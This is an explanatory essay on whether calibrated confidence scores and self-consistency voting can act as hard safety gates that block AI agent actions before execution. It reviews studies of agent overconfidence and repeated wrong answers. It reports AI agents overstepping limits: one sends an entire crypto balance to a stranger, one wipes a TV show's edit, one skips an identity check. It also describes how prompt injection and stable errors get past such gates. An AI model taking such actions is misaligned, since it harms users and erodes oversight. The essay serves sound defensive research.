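# Whether calibration and self-consistency can set a hard safety boundary before an AI action runs

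## What a check before execution is asked to guarantee

AI agents are programs in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. People use them to send email, move money, delete files and control machines. Models make mistakes, and outsiders can sometimes trick them, so developers often add a check, called a gate, that allows or blocks a proposed action before it takes effect.

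Many gates rely on a probability. A gate may use a confidence score, which estimates how likely a statement or action is to be right, and allow whatever scores above a threshold. These scores are easier to use when they are calibrated, meaning that nine in ten of the cases scored 0.9 turn out to be right. A gate may also ask one model the same question several times and go ahead if the answers agree, which researchers call self-consistency. People disagree about whether these methods can provide a hard boundary, meaning a gate that blocks every forbidden action whatever the input, given a written rule and stated assumptions. The weaker alternative is probabilistic assurance, which is evidence or proof that harm is rare but does not rule it out in any single case.

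### From proposal to effect

When a model uses a tool to send an email, the developer's application sends it, not the model. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, documentation for developers who build on its Claude models, describes the sequence. The developer gives the model a list of tools and the input format for each. To use a tool, the model outputs a structured request with the tool's name and arguments, such as a recipient and the text of a message. The application reads the request, runs the operation and returns the result to the model, which then continues and may make another request. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes the same division of labour for the models it hosts.

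The gate sits between the model's request for an action and its execution. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) lists where common agent frameworks allow one. Claude Code and Cursor, two coding agents, call a hook (a piece of the operator's own code) and wait for its result before they run anything. The framework, not the model, calls the hook, so a bad request still goes through the check even if it comes from a prompt injection, which is text that an attacker plants in a web page or email to redirect the model. This only works where the operator controls execution. Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers, and the developer's application usually receives those requests after the tools have run, which is too late for a gate in the application to block them.

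With machines, it can be too late to intervene well before anything visible happens. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), a review by Barak Or, the founder of a company in this field, describes a warehouse robot moving at 1.2 metres per second. Given its reaction time, braking power and a safety margin, the robot needs 0.95 metres to stop. If a blocked view leaves only 0.8 metres of reliably clear floor, the gate has to refuse the motion, however plausible the plan looks. The review therefore proposes a score that counts an intervention only if it comes while the system can still hold the action back.

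All this would matter less if operators could undo mistakes afterwards. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort tool calls into five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable at a known cost, hard to recover, and irreversible. An action is restorable only if the earlier state is on record, the agent's side has the authority to write it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. An email to an outsider fails the last condition, because deleting the message does not make the reader forget it. Of the 536 tools in their draft registry, 203 have some effect, and 115 of those are labelled irreversible.

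That 57% share is rough because the labels are draft judgments. When one of the two authors reviewed a sample with AI help, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft. Where they differed, the review was usually more cautious, and it classed 65 of the sampled tools as irreversible, compared with 34 in the draft. Undoing an action can also cause damage. In the authors' file tests, restoring the whole earlier version always erased any later work by a colleague.

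*Parallax* (2026) proposes that agents save a snapshot before every destructive step, but acknowledges that rollback works only within the system's own domain. Checks before execution matter more for effects outside it, and the paper proposes requiring human approval when those effects are irreversible. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) generalizes this into a rule that the less repairable an action is, the more evidence and independent review it should get beforehand. The rule seems right, but it doesn't specify what kind of evidence would be enough.

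### An assistant with three rules

A concrete case helps here. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, follows an assistant that can send email and transfer money for its user, under three rules:

- It never emails personal data to a recipient who is not on an approved list.
- It never lets the total that it transfers to any one recipient in a day exceed a cap c.
- It sends nothing further once the user has revoked its access.

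The cap rule needs only arithmetic. The gate keeps a running total for each recipient and day, and allows a transfer of amount v only if the total so far plus v is at most c. The revocation rule needs only a single stored fact about whether access still stands. For the personal-data rule, a program can compare a recipient with a list exactly, but someone or something has to judge whether a paragraph contains personal data, and Ray treats that judge as fallible. For example, a classifier or a language model can only estimate whether a message that describes a patient without naming her counts as personal data.

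A loss in February 2026 suggests that the cap rule is useful despite its simplicity. The developer Nik Pash, writing as pashpashpash, described the loss in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. Pash had given an agent a wallet and let it trade and post online, and it began sending strangers a few hundred dollars' worth of a crypto token. A crash then forced a new session, which had no record that the wallet already held 52 million tokens. The agent bought about $300 worth for a stranger who had asked for money. It checked the balance after the purchase instead of before, mistook the whole balance for what it had just bought, and sent all of it.

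Pash at first suspected an attack and found none. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, puts the loss at $441,000 and notes that blockchain transactions are irreversible. A cap of $1,000 per recipient per day would have blocked the transfer without assessing the model's reasoning, although the check would have needed a reliable price for the token. Deletions can also be irreversible. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports that an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished season.

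### Two ways for a gate to be wrong

The miss rate, β = P(allow | forbidden), is the share of forbidden or harmful actions that a gate allows. The false-block rate, P(block | acceptable), is the share of acceptable actions that it blocks. Some authors report the complement of the miss rate, 1 − β. For example, Or counts the share of invalid proposals that the gate blocks, changes or passes to a human.

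Neither rate gives the frequency of harm, because that also depends on how often the agent proposes something forbidden. If one email in 500 would break the personal-data rule and β is 2%, one email in 25,000 leaks personal data. If an attacker can get the agent to propose only leaks, one email in 50 leaks personal data with the same gate and β.

A low miss rate is easy to achieve if nobody checks how many harmless actions the gate blocks. A gate that blocks everything never misses. An operator could instead block every email to anyone off the approved list. That gate enforces the personal-data rule without having to recognise personal data, but it also stops every harmless message to a new contact. Ray measured one example of this trade-off, using a small language model as the judge in 949 test episodes with planted attacks. Successful attacks fell from 45 to 4, but the gate blocked 78%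 of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 25% to 18%.

### Four strengths of guarantee

People use the word "guarantee" for at least four different things, and much of the disagreement about gates comes from sliding between them.

The weakest guarantee is an error rate measured by running the gate on labelled cases. For the assistant, the result might be that the gate let through 12 of 1,000 test emails that broke the personal-data rule. Statisticians can put an interval around that rate, but applying it to real use requires assuming that conditions stay the same. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles safely. That record supports a failure rate below about one per million miles only while conditions hold, and other drivers may become more aggressive around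 such cars as they get used to them.

A bound on average adds a proof to the count. The operator sets a risk budget δ, the highest acceptable probability of harm, and chooses the gate's threshold by a procedure that ensures the probability of a miss is at most δ. That probability is an average over future cases and over the random draw of the sample used to set the threshold. If δ is 1%, then on average at most 1% of the forbidden emails the assistant tries to send get out, provided they resemble the emails in the sample. But if one forbidden email in a hundred is in Welsh, the gate can miss every Welsh one and still meet the bound, as long as it catches the rest.

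A bound for each case or group closes that gap, because the limit has to hold in each one separately. At most 1% of the assistant's forbidden Welsh emails get sent, and the same limit applies to its forbidden English emails, payroll files and medical letters. In its strictest form, the bound holds for each individual email. This is a much stronger guarantee, but it is still probabilistic.

A bound that holds for every input, relative to a specification, involves no rate. The specification is a written, checkable statement of what is forbidden. For the assistant, the bound means that no sequence of proposed transfers, whatever prompted it, takes any recipient's total for the day above c. Ray calls a gate sound if it follows the rule on every possible stream of proposals. This is the only hard boundary of the four. It covers only what the specification forbids, so a payment of just under c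 to a fraudster goes through.

Researchers recognise the difference between a guarantee that covers every case and one that bounds a probability or an average, but their terms do not always show it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) uses the heading "guaranteed safety by design" both for systems that are certain to meet their specification and for systems that meet it with a guaranteed probability. Dalrymple and colleagues accept as a "quantitative safety guarantee" a proof for all inputs, a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation or, where neither is available, an estimate of such a bound that converges with more computation. Ray uses "certified" both for enforcement on every stream and for a bound that holds on average. An operator who is told only that a gate has a guarantee therefore learns little about what it might let through.

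### The case against odds, and two replies

In January 2026, Andrew Green of MNDe Systems argued for a strict guarantee. Green was presenting a rule checker called Orbit, and so had a commercial interest in the conclusion. Green argued that probabilities are a way to manage risk, which is fine for a spam filter, where a miss does little harm. But at the moment of execution, in Green's view, the operator needs a yes or no on whether this exact action is permitted, with the same answer every time anyone runs the check.

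Green gives several reasons. Even if errors are rare per action, an error becomes likely over enough actions. Retraining, shifting data or a different random seed can change a model's answer, so an auditor may be unable to reconstruct why a payment went through. Some systems also proceed when they are unsure, whereas Green wants them to block the action.

These points are separable, and some are stronger than others. Repeatability does not require a fixed rule, since an operator can freeze a classifier and its threshold and get the same verdict on the same email for years, even when that verdict wrongly clears a leak. This consistency helps an auditor but does not protect the person whose data was leaked. The argument needs a bound that holds for every input, which repeatability alone does not provide. The point about accumulation is stronger because it applies to any gate that has a miss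 rate above zero and keeps receiving forbidden proposals. Even so, Green's demand is easy to meet for the cap but hard to meet for personal data, because someone must first define personal data in a form that a machine can check exactly.

One reply is that every guarantee, even a hard one, depends on assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues define even their strongest form of guarantee relative to a specification and a model of the world, and the cap rule relies on a clock that the agent cannot alter. If hard boundaries also fail when their assumptions fail, perhaps they differ from a well-calibrated threshold only in degree. But Dalrymple and colleagues stress that testing also rests on strong assumptions, such as that the test inputs resemble those the system will receive in use. The main question is then whether some assumptions are easier to check, and harder for an attacker to break, than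 others.

The other reply is that safety engineering normally accepts a low enough probability of failure rather than requiring zero. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator for makers of large aircraft, gives numerical limits. A failure that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft, is acceptable at a probability of around one in a billion per flight hour.

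In addition to a low probability of failure, the FAA requires that no single failure lead to a catastrophe. It also regards a calculation alone as generally insufficient to show that a failure is improbable enough, because the analysis is itself uncertain. If a model judge is the only check before a dangerous tool runs, one error by the judge lets the action through. By analogy, the judge would fail the single-failure requirement whatever its measured miss rate.

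A leaked address does less harm than a plane crash, and the FAA allows higher failure rates when the consequences are less severe. The allowed rate rises by a factor of a hundred for each step down in severity, to about one per ten million flight hours for a failure that could kill a few people and one per hundred thousand for one that might injure some. How much of this scheme applies to AI agents depends on what the action can do, and on whether anyone can estimate how often a check misses an unsafe action as well as engineers can estimate how often a pump fails.

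## Confidence scores and calibration

Aviation engineers can use numerical limits because they have long records of how often parts fail. An action that an AI agent proposes usually has no such record, so many gates use a confidence score instead. How much protection such a gate gives depends on what the score estimates and how closely the estimates match what happens.

### Where a score comes from

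A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it computes a probability for every possible next token. Developers can combine the probabilities of the tokens in an action request into one score. The score measures how likely the model was to write that request, not how likely the request is to be right. As Or states formally, a high probability of an action under the model's policy does not imply that a gate should authorise it.

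A developer can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, or have a second model read the proposal and give its own estimate. A third option is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) and predicts whether the output is right. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that only the stated percentage is practical for most users of frontier models. Commercial interfaces hide the internal values, a trained predictor needs labelled data for each model, and a second model adds delay and cost.

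The best kind of confidence score can change when the model changes. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure*, compared token probabilities with the model's stated confidence on recorded runs of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in three text-based environments. At first, token probabilities predicted success better in all three. Hathidara then trained the model to state its confidence more accurately, and stated confidence became the better predictor. In two of the environments, token probabilities became worse than guessing because the model now gave its highest probabilities to the wording of steps from failed runs. Operators therefore have to test the scores again after updating a model.

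### Measuring calibration

If c is the score and Y is 1 for a right outcome and 0 for a wrong one, calibration means that P(Y = 1 | c = p) = p. Few test sets have enough cases to check this at every value of p, so researchers sort the cases into bins, such as all scores from 0.8 to 0.9, and compute the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |y_b − c_b|

Here N is the number of cases, n_b is the number in bin b, y_b is the share of that bin that turned out right, and c_b is the bin's average score. Suppose a model scores 100 actions at 0.9 and another 100 at 0.6. If 80 of the first group and 60 of the second turn out right, the gaps are 0.1 and 0, and the ECE is ½ × 0.1 + ½ × 0 = 0.05. Scale AI, which runs a leaderboard for the question-answering benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, reports a root-mean-square version of the ECE, which gives large gaps more weight.

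Expected calibration error (ECE) averages over all bins, which makes it a reasonable summary of a model, but a gate depends mostly on the top bins because they hold the actions it allows. Suppose 1% of an agent's actions score around 0.99 and only half of these are right. That bin adds 0.01 × 0.49, or about 0.005, to the ECE. The overall ECE could still be very low, even though half the actions allowed by a gate that accepts only this bin would be wrong.

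### A calibrated score that separates nothing

Suppose 1% of an agent's proposed actions are harmful, and a predictor gives every action a 99% chance of being safe. The predictor is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, because 99% of the actions are safe. But it can't distinguish safe actions from harmful ones. A gate with a threshold of 98% would allow every action, giving it a miss rate of 100%, while a threshold of 99.5% would block every action.

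This predictor lacks discrimination, the ability to give good cases higher scores than bad ones. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen good case scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counted as half. A perfect ranking gives 1, while guessing and the constant predictor both give 0.5. Rabanser and colleagues also use the Brier score, the average of (c − Y)², which gets worse with poor calibration and with poor discrimination. It can mislead when harm is rare, since the constant predictor scores 0.0099, close to the perfect score of 0.

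Operators can improve calibration without improving discrimination, the score's ability to separate safe actions from unsafe ones. Platt scaling, a common method, fits a curve that converts raw scores into probabilities meant to match observed frequencies. If the curve always rises, the ranking of actions stays the same, so any threshold on the corrected score lets through the same actions as some threshold on the raw score. Such recalibration cannot lower a gate's miss rate without raising its false-block rate.

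Scores that are all too high but still rank actions well are more useful than calibrated scores that rank them poorly. An operator can choose a threshold from labelled examples without reading the scores as probabilities. For a gate that only allows or blocks actions, I would therefore look at discrimination before calibration.

### How well agents predict their own success

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models predict their own success on 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs that usually span several files. Three models attempted the tasks, and automated tests determined whether each repair worked. A separate agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. In one condition, it saw only the task and the existing code, before any attempt. In another, it reviewed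 the finished repair. A variant of that review included instructions to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average prediction before the attempt | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average prediction after the attempt | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average prediction after a bug hunt | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the attempt | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
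| AUROC after the attempt | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after a bug hunt | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

The average predictions are all far too high, but the AUROC figures are a bigger problem for a gate. Across all models and methods, 62% of the predictions on failed tasks were 70% or higher. A gate that accepted work at that threshold would have had a miss rate of 62%, counting each accepted failed repair as a miss.

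All three models ranked tasks slightly better before the attempt than after it, despite having less information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking repair reassures the reviewer. On one task, the estimated chance of success was 45% before the attempt, because the agent did not know the exact setting the browser engine needed. The estimate rose to 82% after a tidy patch was written, but the patch failed. The differences and the samples are small, so the pattern is suggestive at best. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% interval runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the attempt and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it.

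The bug hunt lowered the predictions of all three models. With GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered them by about the same amount for good and bad repairs, so it did not help distinguish them. Platt scaling of the ordinary review did far better on calibration, cutting the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to 0.01, which is almost perfect. But the scaled score still ranked a good repair above a bad one only 58% of the time.

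Rabanser and colleagues studied how such results change over model generations. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and May 2026, on 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Each model did every task five times and rated its own confidence from 0 to 100 when it finished. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination generally improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse.

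In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, overall ECE ranges from 0.64 for the worst agent to 0.07 for the best, while AUROC ranges only from 0.54 to 0.75. The most accurate agent completed 80% of its tasks but tied for the lowest AUROC, so its confidence scores barely distinguished the tasks it failed from those it completed.

Confidence scores have improved with newer models and may improve further. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives an AUROC of 0.57 for a model from December 2025, and Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives 0.72 for its successor from April 2026. ECE fell from 0.27 to 0.11 over the same four months. The top-ranked agent on GAIA, according to Princeton's *Benchmark* page, reaches an ECE of 0.03 and an AUROC of 0.80. But an AUROC of 0.80 means that when a failed task is compared with a successful one, the failed task gets the higher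 score one time in five. These ratings also come after the task is finished, too late for a gate to stop any of its actions.

### Training an agent to expect failure

Hathidara's main experiment comes closer to what a gate needs, because the agent states its confidence along with each action, before it sees the result. The agent, again Qwen2.5-7B, worked in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. At every step it gave the probability that the whole attempt would succeed.

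During training, the agent attempted each task six times, and every step in an attempt was labeled with that attempt's outcome, Y (1 for success, 0 for failure). The reward for a stated confidence c was 1 − (c − Y)². If the true probability of success is p, the average reward is 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)². This is highest when c = p, so the agent gets less reward on average if it overstates or understates its chances.

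Across all steps, ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward. Much of that drop came from the agent learning how rare success was. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, and the agent's average confidence dropped from 48% to between 8% and 16%. As Hathidara points out, an agent that stated the base rate every time would have an ECE near zero, like the constant predictor above.

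Training improved discrimination somewhat. Over the first three steps of an attempt, AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, 56% to 66% belonged to successful attempts, up from 49% before training. Overall, 20% of attempts succeeded. That would help an operator decide which tasks to hand to a person, but the agent had mainly learned to tell hard tasks from easy ones. When Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, training did not measurably improve discrimination in ALFWorld, although it helped somewhat in the early steps in a second environment, TextWorld. A gate's job is closer to this same-task comparison, because it has to judge a particular action within a task that is already under way.

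Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) found similar limits in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, which tested four models on runs of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the step number alone. Averaging over whole runs also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in a run.

Lin and colleagues also show that calibrated scores for single steps do not give a calibrated score for the whole run. For example, if each step of a two-step run is right 90% of the time and scored 0.9, the whole run is free of error 90% of the time when the errors always occur together, but only 80% of the time when they never do. The step scores are perfectly calibrated in both cases, so an operator cannot tell from them which case applies.

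### Success is not permission

All of these studies measure confidence that a task will succeed, but a gate has to check whether an action is harmless or authorised. An agent can be correctly confident that a forbidden action will work. Suppose a deceptive email causes the assistant to propose a transfer above the daily cap. The account exists, the balance is sufficient and the payment system is running, so a well-calibrated agent might put the chance of success at 99%. A gate that allows high-confidence actions would let the transfer through, and making the agent more capable would only raise the score.

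Rabanser and colleagues therefore measure compliance with rules separately from success. They give the example of an airline agent that changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller offers a booking reference. The caller is the real account holder, so the task succeeds and nobody is harmed, but someone who guessed a reference could get a booking changed the same way.

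The two Princeton pages show that success on the airline tasks rose from 60% with GPT-5.2 to 80% with GPT-5.5, and self-prediction improved as described above. The share of runs without a rule violation fell slightly, from 94.9% to 93.6%. That drop may mean nothing, since there were only 26 tasks and a language model judged the violations. But there is no sign that better self-prediction made the model any better at following the rules.

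Or's definition of a silent failure also separates permission from outcome. It includes any case where the gate authorises an action without sufficient evidence, even if the action turns out to be safe. A robot that crosses an aisle using an outdated map has failed in this sense even if the aisle is empty.

Developers can build a score for harm instead of success by asking a model a different question or training a classifier on harmful actions. They have to test that score separately on labelled examples of harm, because good calibration for success does not ensure good calibration for harm. A probability is unsuitable for rules that a program can check exactly, such as the revocation rule.

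### Weighing probability against loss

Suppose a gate has a calibrated probability of harm, p. If the harm would cause a loss L and running the action brings a benefit B, the operator can allow the action whenever p × L < B. This expected-loss rule is the best argument for calibration. Among actions with score p, a share p are harmful, so allowing them causes an average loss of p × L and brings a benefit of B. No other way of using the same score gives a better average result.

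Because the rule includes the benefit lost when a gate blocks a useful action, it also shows why zero tolerance can be a mistake. With calibrated probabilities, the same gate can allow more risk for a calendar invitation than for a bank transfer, for reasons anyone can inspect.

Even the constant predictor has some value here. For the agent whose actions are harmful 1% of the time, if B is $10 and L is $500, the expected loss is $5 per action, so the gate allows everything and the operator gains $5 per action on average. If L is $5,000, the expected loss is $50, so the gate blocks everything and the operator gains nothing. A predictor that perfectly separated harmful actions from harmless ones would earn the operator $9.90 per proposed action in both cases. Calibration lets the operator make the best use of the information in a score, but discrimination determines how much information the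 score contains.

This rule is hard to apply when the possible loss is large. If L is $10 million and B is $10, the gate should allow the action only when p is below one in a million. Hathidara's agents state their confidence in whole percentages, so the smallest risk they can report above zero is 1%. At that risk, the expected loss is $100,000, for a benefit of $10. The gate would allow the action at a stated risk of 0% and block it at 1%, so the decision would depend on how the model rounds.

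A finer scale would not solve the problem, because someone would still have to check that the scores are accurate. An ECE of 0.01 is excellent by the standards of these studies, but it means an average gap of one percentage point, which is 10,000 times the one-in-a-million threshold. If the score is one in a million but the true risk is one in 100,000, the operator loses $100 on average for every $10 gained. Telling those two risks apart takes far more labelled cases than the 100 tasks that Kaddour and colleagues used, and few datasets of agent actions are nearly large enough.

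The rule is practical when potential losses are small. A shop that lets an agent issue $50 refunds, and saves $1 of staff time on each one, only needs to know whether the risk of a wrongful refund is below 2%. It can check this with a modest set of past cases, as long as future requests resemble them.

The rule also requires assigning a numerical loss to every harm, but some prohibitions apply regardless of the expected loss. If a user revokes the assistant's access, the assistant is forbidden to send another email, however small p × L is compared with the email's benefits.

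## Agreement between repeated answers

A developer can ask a model the same question several times and check whether the answers match, instead of asking the model how confident it is. This requires no labelled examples or access to the model's internal values, and it often makes models more accurate. But a gate that relies on agreement will let through a wrong answer if the model gives it every time, so the gate's safety depends on how often that happens.

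### How self-consistency works

The method comes from Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. It applies to questions that a model answers after reasoning in writing:

1. Send the same prompt K times, with some randomness in the choice of each token, so that the reasoning varies between samples.
2. Ignore the reasoning and group the final answers that mean the same thing, such as "$18" and "18 dollars".
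3. Return the answer with the largest group.

Many developers now also use that group's size divided by K as a confidence score. Wang and colleagues expected voting to work because different lines of correct reasoning lead to the same answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different ones. With 40 samples per question, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on school-level word problems from 56.5% to 74.4%.

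Repeated answers are easier to group when they are numbers than when they are actions. Two transfers match if they have the same recipient and amount, but two drafts of an email rarely match word for word, so a program has to judge whether they convey the same message. That program can group two drafts with the same gist even if only one includes a patient's address, which hides the violation of the personal-data rule that the gate is meant to catch.

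### What a vote amplifies

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each sample is right with probability p, independently of the others. With p = 0.6 and three samples, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right about 65% of the time, compared with 60% for a single sample. For any odd K, the formula is

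P(majority right) = Σ_{j > K/2} C(K, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(K − j)

where C(K, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the K samples are right. At p = 0.6, this gives about 75% for K = 11 and 98% for K = 101.

When each sample has a 40% chance of being correct (p = 0.4), the chance of a wrong majority is 75% with 11 samples and 98% with 101. Taking more samples reduces random variation, so the vote settles on the answer the model is most likely to give, even when that answer is wrong.

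When a question has more than two possible answers, the result of a vote depends as much on how the errors are spread as on accuracy. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and each of seven wrong answers 10% of the time, the right answer will almost always win a vote over many samples. The wrong answer will almost always win if the model is right 45% of the time but gives the same wrong answer the other 55%.

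In *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, Li and Long (2026) call voting a "mode amplifier", where the mode is the most common answer. They tested two small models on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and for both models, wrong answers outvoted right ones on more than a quarter of the problems.

Average accuracy can hide the harm that voting does on individual questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) compared voting with single samples on the 198 graduate-level science questions of the GPQA Diamond benchmark. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 57% of the questions for a small Qwen model and on 66% for a small Llama model. Average accuracy still rose from 34% to 37% for Qwen and from 27% to 31% for Llama, because voting helped a great deal on a few questions.

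### Errors that repeat

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that voting cannot remove. They call an error self-consistent if the model's default answer is wrong and 15 further samples all mean the same thing. They tested semantic entropy, a standard error detector that groups samples by meaning and measures how widely they spread. For Llama 3.1 8B on a set of science questions, the detector's AUROC was 0.88 on errors that varied between samples and 0.46 on self-consistent errors, which is slightly worse than guessing.

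Some of that drop follows from the definition, because the experiment selected errors with complete agreement, while some correct answers have less agreement. But detectors that don't use agreement also got worse. AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.63 for token probabilities and from 0.92 to 0.79 for a probe. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied across repeated answers than smaller models did, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Checking agreement may therefore miss a larger share of errors as models grow.

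Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured how reliable answers would be if a system accepted them because they agreed. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course drew 50 samples per question from three GPT-4.1 models. Agreement correlated positively but weakly with correctness in every test, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59 (1 would be a perfect match). The full GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of samples on 77% of its GPQA Diamond runs, but that answer was wrong in 48% of those runs.

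On GPQA Diamond, a gate that accepted GPT-4.1's answers at 80% agreement would have been wrong on 48% of those it accepted. The benchmark is deliberately hard and GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so this figure does not estimate the error rate of current agents on routine work. When a smaller GPT-4.1 model was told to reason step by step, 28% of its high-agreement answers were wrong.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, used Ding's data to investigate why independent samples so often agree on a wrong answer. For each question, they estimated from other runs how often the model chose each wrong answer. They then simulated independent draws with those frequencies and compared how often the draws agreed with how often the answers agreed in real runs whose majority was wrong.

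The simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of that agreement on GPQA Diamond and 59% to 78% on AIME, a mathematics competition. For five open models sampled for the study, it reproduced nearly all of it. A stable preference for one wrong answer can therefore explain most wrong majorities. Independent samples can still agree, just as tosses of a heavily weighted coin mostly land on the same side.

### Reasoning makes errors fewer and more alike

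Ding did not study models that reason at length before they answer, as many current models do. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, isolated the effect of this reasoning using two open Qwen3 models, with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters. In both models, a setting turns the reasoning on or off without changing the weights (the learned numbers that define the model). Each model answered every question eight times in each mode.

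Althoubi's main measure is the collision index, the probability that two wrong answers to the same question, drawn at random, are identical:

C = Σ_a n_a (n_a − 1) / (n (n − 1))

Here n is the number of wrong samples for the question, and n_a is the number that gave the wrong answer a. If six of the eight samples are wrong, with four giving 12 and two giving 15, the index is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1) / (6 × 5), or about 0.47. It would be 0 if all six wrong answers were different and 1 if they were all the same.

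| Collision index | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME (mathematics) | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC (mathematics) | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond (four options) | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro (ten options) | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

The index rose in all ten comparisons. Reasoning also made the models more accurate, so the errors in the two modes came partly from different questions. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on questions where both modes produced at least two wrong answers. One of the ten comparisons had too few such questions, and the index rose in the other nine. A habit such as picking the first option can't explain the rise on the multiple-choice tests either, because both modes used the same weights and prompts.

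A fall in the number of errors roughly offset this. The share of questions on which fewer than half of the samples were right dropped from 37% to 14% on average, a factor of 2.7. Voting captured about the same fraction of the available improvement on MATH-500 in both modes.

When a model's errors agree more often, a gate that relies on agreement will tend to miss a larger share of them. Making fewer errors does not offset this, because the miss rate depends only on the errors that reach the gate. The total number of errors that get through may still fall, because the model makes fewer to begin with. Reasoning may therefore help an operator who wants less harm overall, but it makes the agreement check a weaker backup.

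Agreement still ranked answers fairly well in this study. Its AUROC was 0.81 to 0.94 with reasoning on and 0.87 to 0.96 with it off. Those figures are better than most of the ones for agents' stated confidence in the previous section, although questions with short, exact answers are an easier test than long tasks. Weighting each vote by a confidence signal was not significantly better than a plain majority vote in any of the 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark.

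### A misread permission

All of these experiments used questions with known answers. Before acting, a model often has to work out what the user has allowed. Suppose a user writes, "You can clear out the old client folder once Dana has confirmed," and the agent treats this as permission to delete the folder now. If the wording, the conversation and the model's habits all favour that interpretation, a second sample will probably contain the same mistake, because only the random choice of tokens has changed.

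In an invented example, a gate uses a model to check whether the user has permitted an action, and it receives 100 forbidden actions. For 90 of them, each sample is a correct "no" with probability 0.95. For the other 10, the model misinterprets the instruction, and each sample is a wrong "yes" with probability 0.95.

A gate that uses a single answer lets through an average of 14 of the 100: 4.5 random slips and 9.5 misreadings. A majority vote over 11 samples removes almost all of the slips but lets through all 10 misreadings. This cuts the miss rate from 14% to 10%, and adding more votes won't lower it further.

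The operator could instead require all 11 samples to answer "yes". The gate would then miss 5.7% of forbidden actions. But if the model also recognises permitted actions with probability 0.95 per sample, the gate would block 43% of permitted actions. If the misreading were completely stable, so that every sample answered "yes", the gate would miss 10% of forbidden actions even under this rule.

Sampling more answers would not have helped the agent that gave away Nik Pash's tokens either, because every sample would have lacked the same record of the wallet. Reading the wallet's history would have supplied the missing information.

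### Judgement and conduct

A gate can also use the model's review of its own output. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested how often ten models approved what they had just produced. In one test, a model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, then had to solve it. This measures agreement between the model's two roles, as writer and solver, rather than between repeated samples.

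Models whose repeated answers agreed more often also reproduced more mistakes from a set that clinicians had confirmed as real medical errors, even after adjusting for the models' scores on a medical exam. The evidence is observational and covers only ten models. Within a single model, consistency on a topic did not predict mistakes on that topic, so an operator cannot use it to pick out the answers to distrust.

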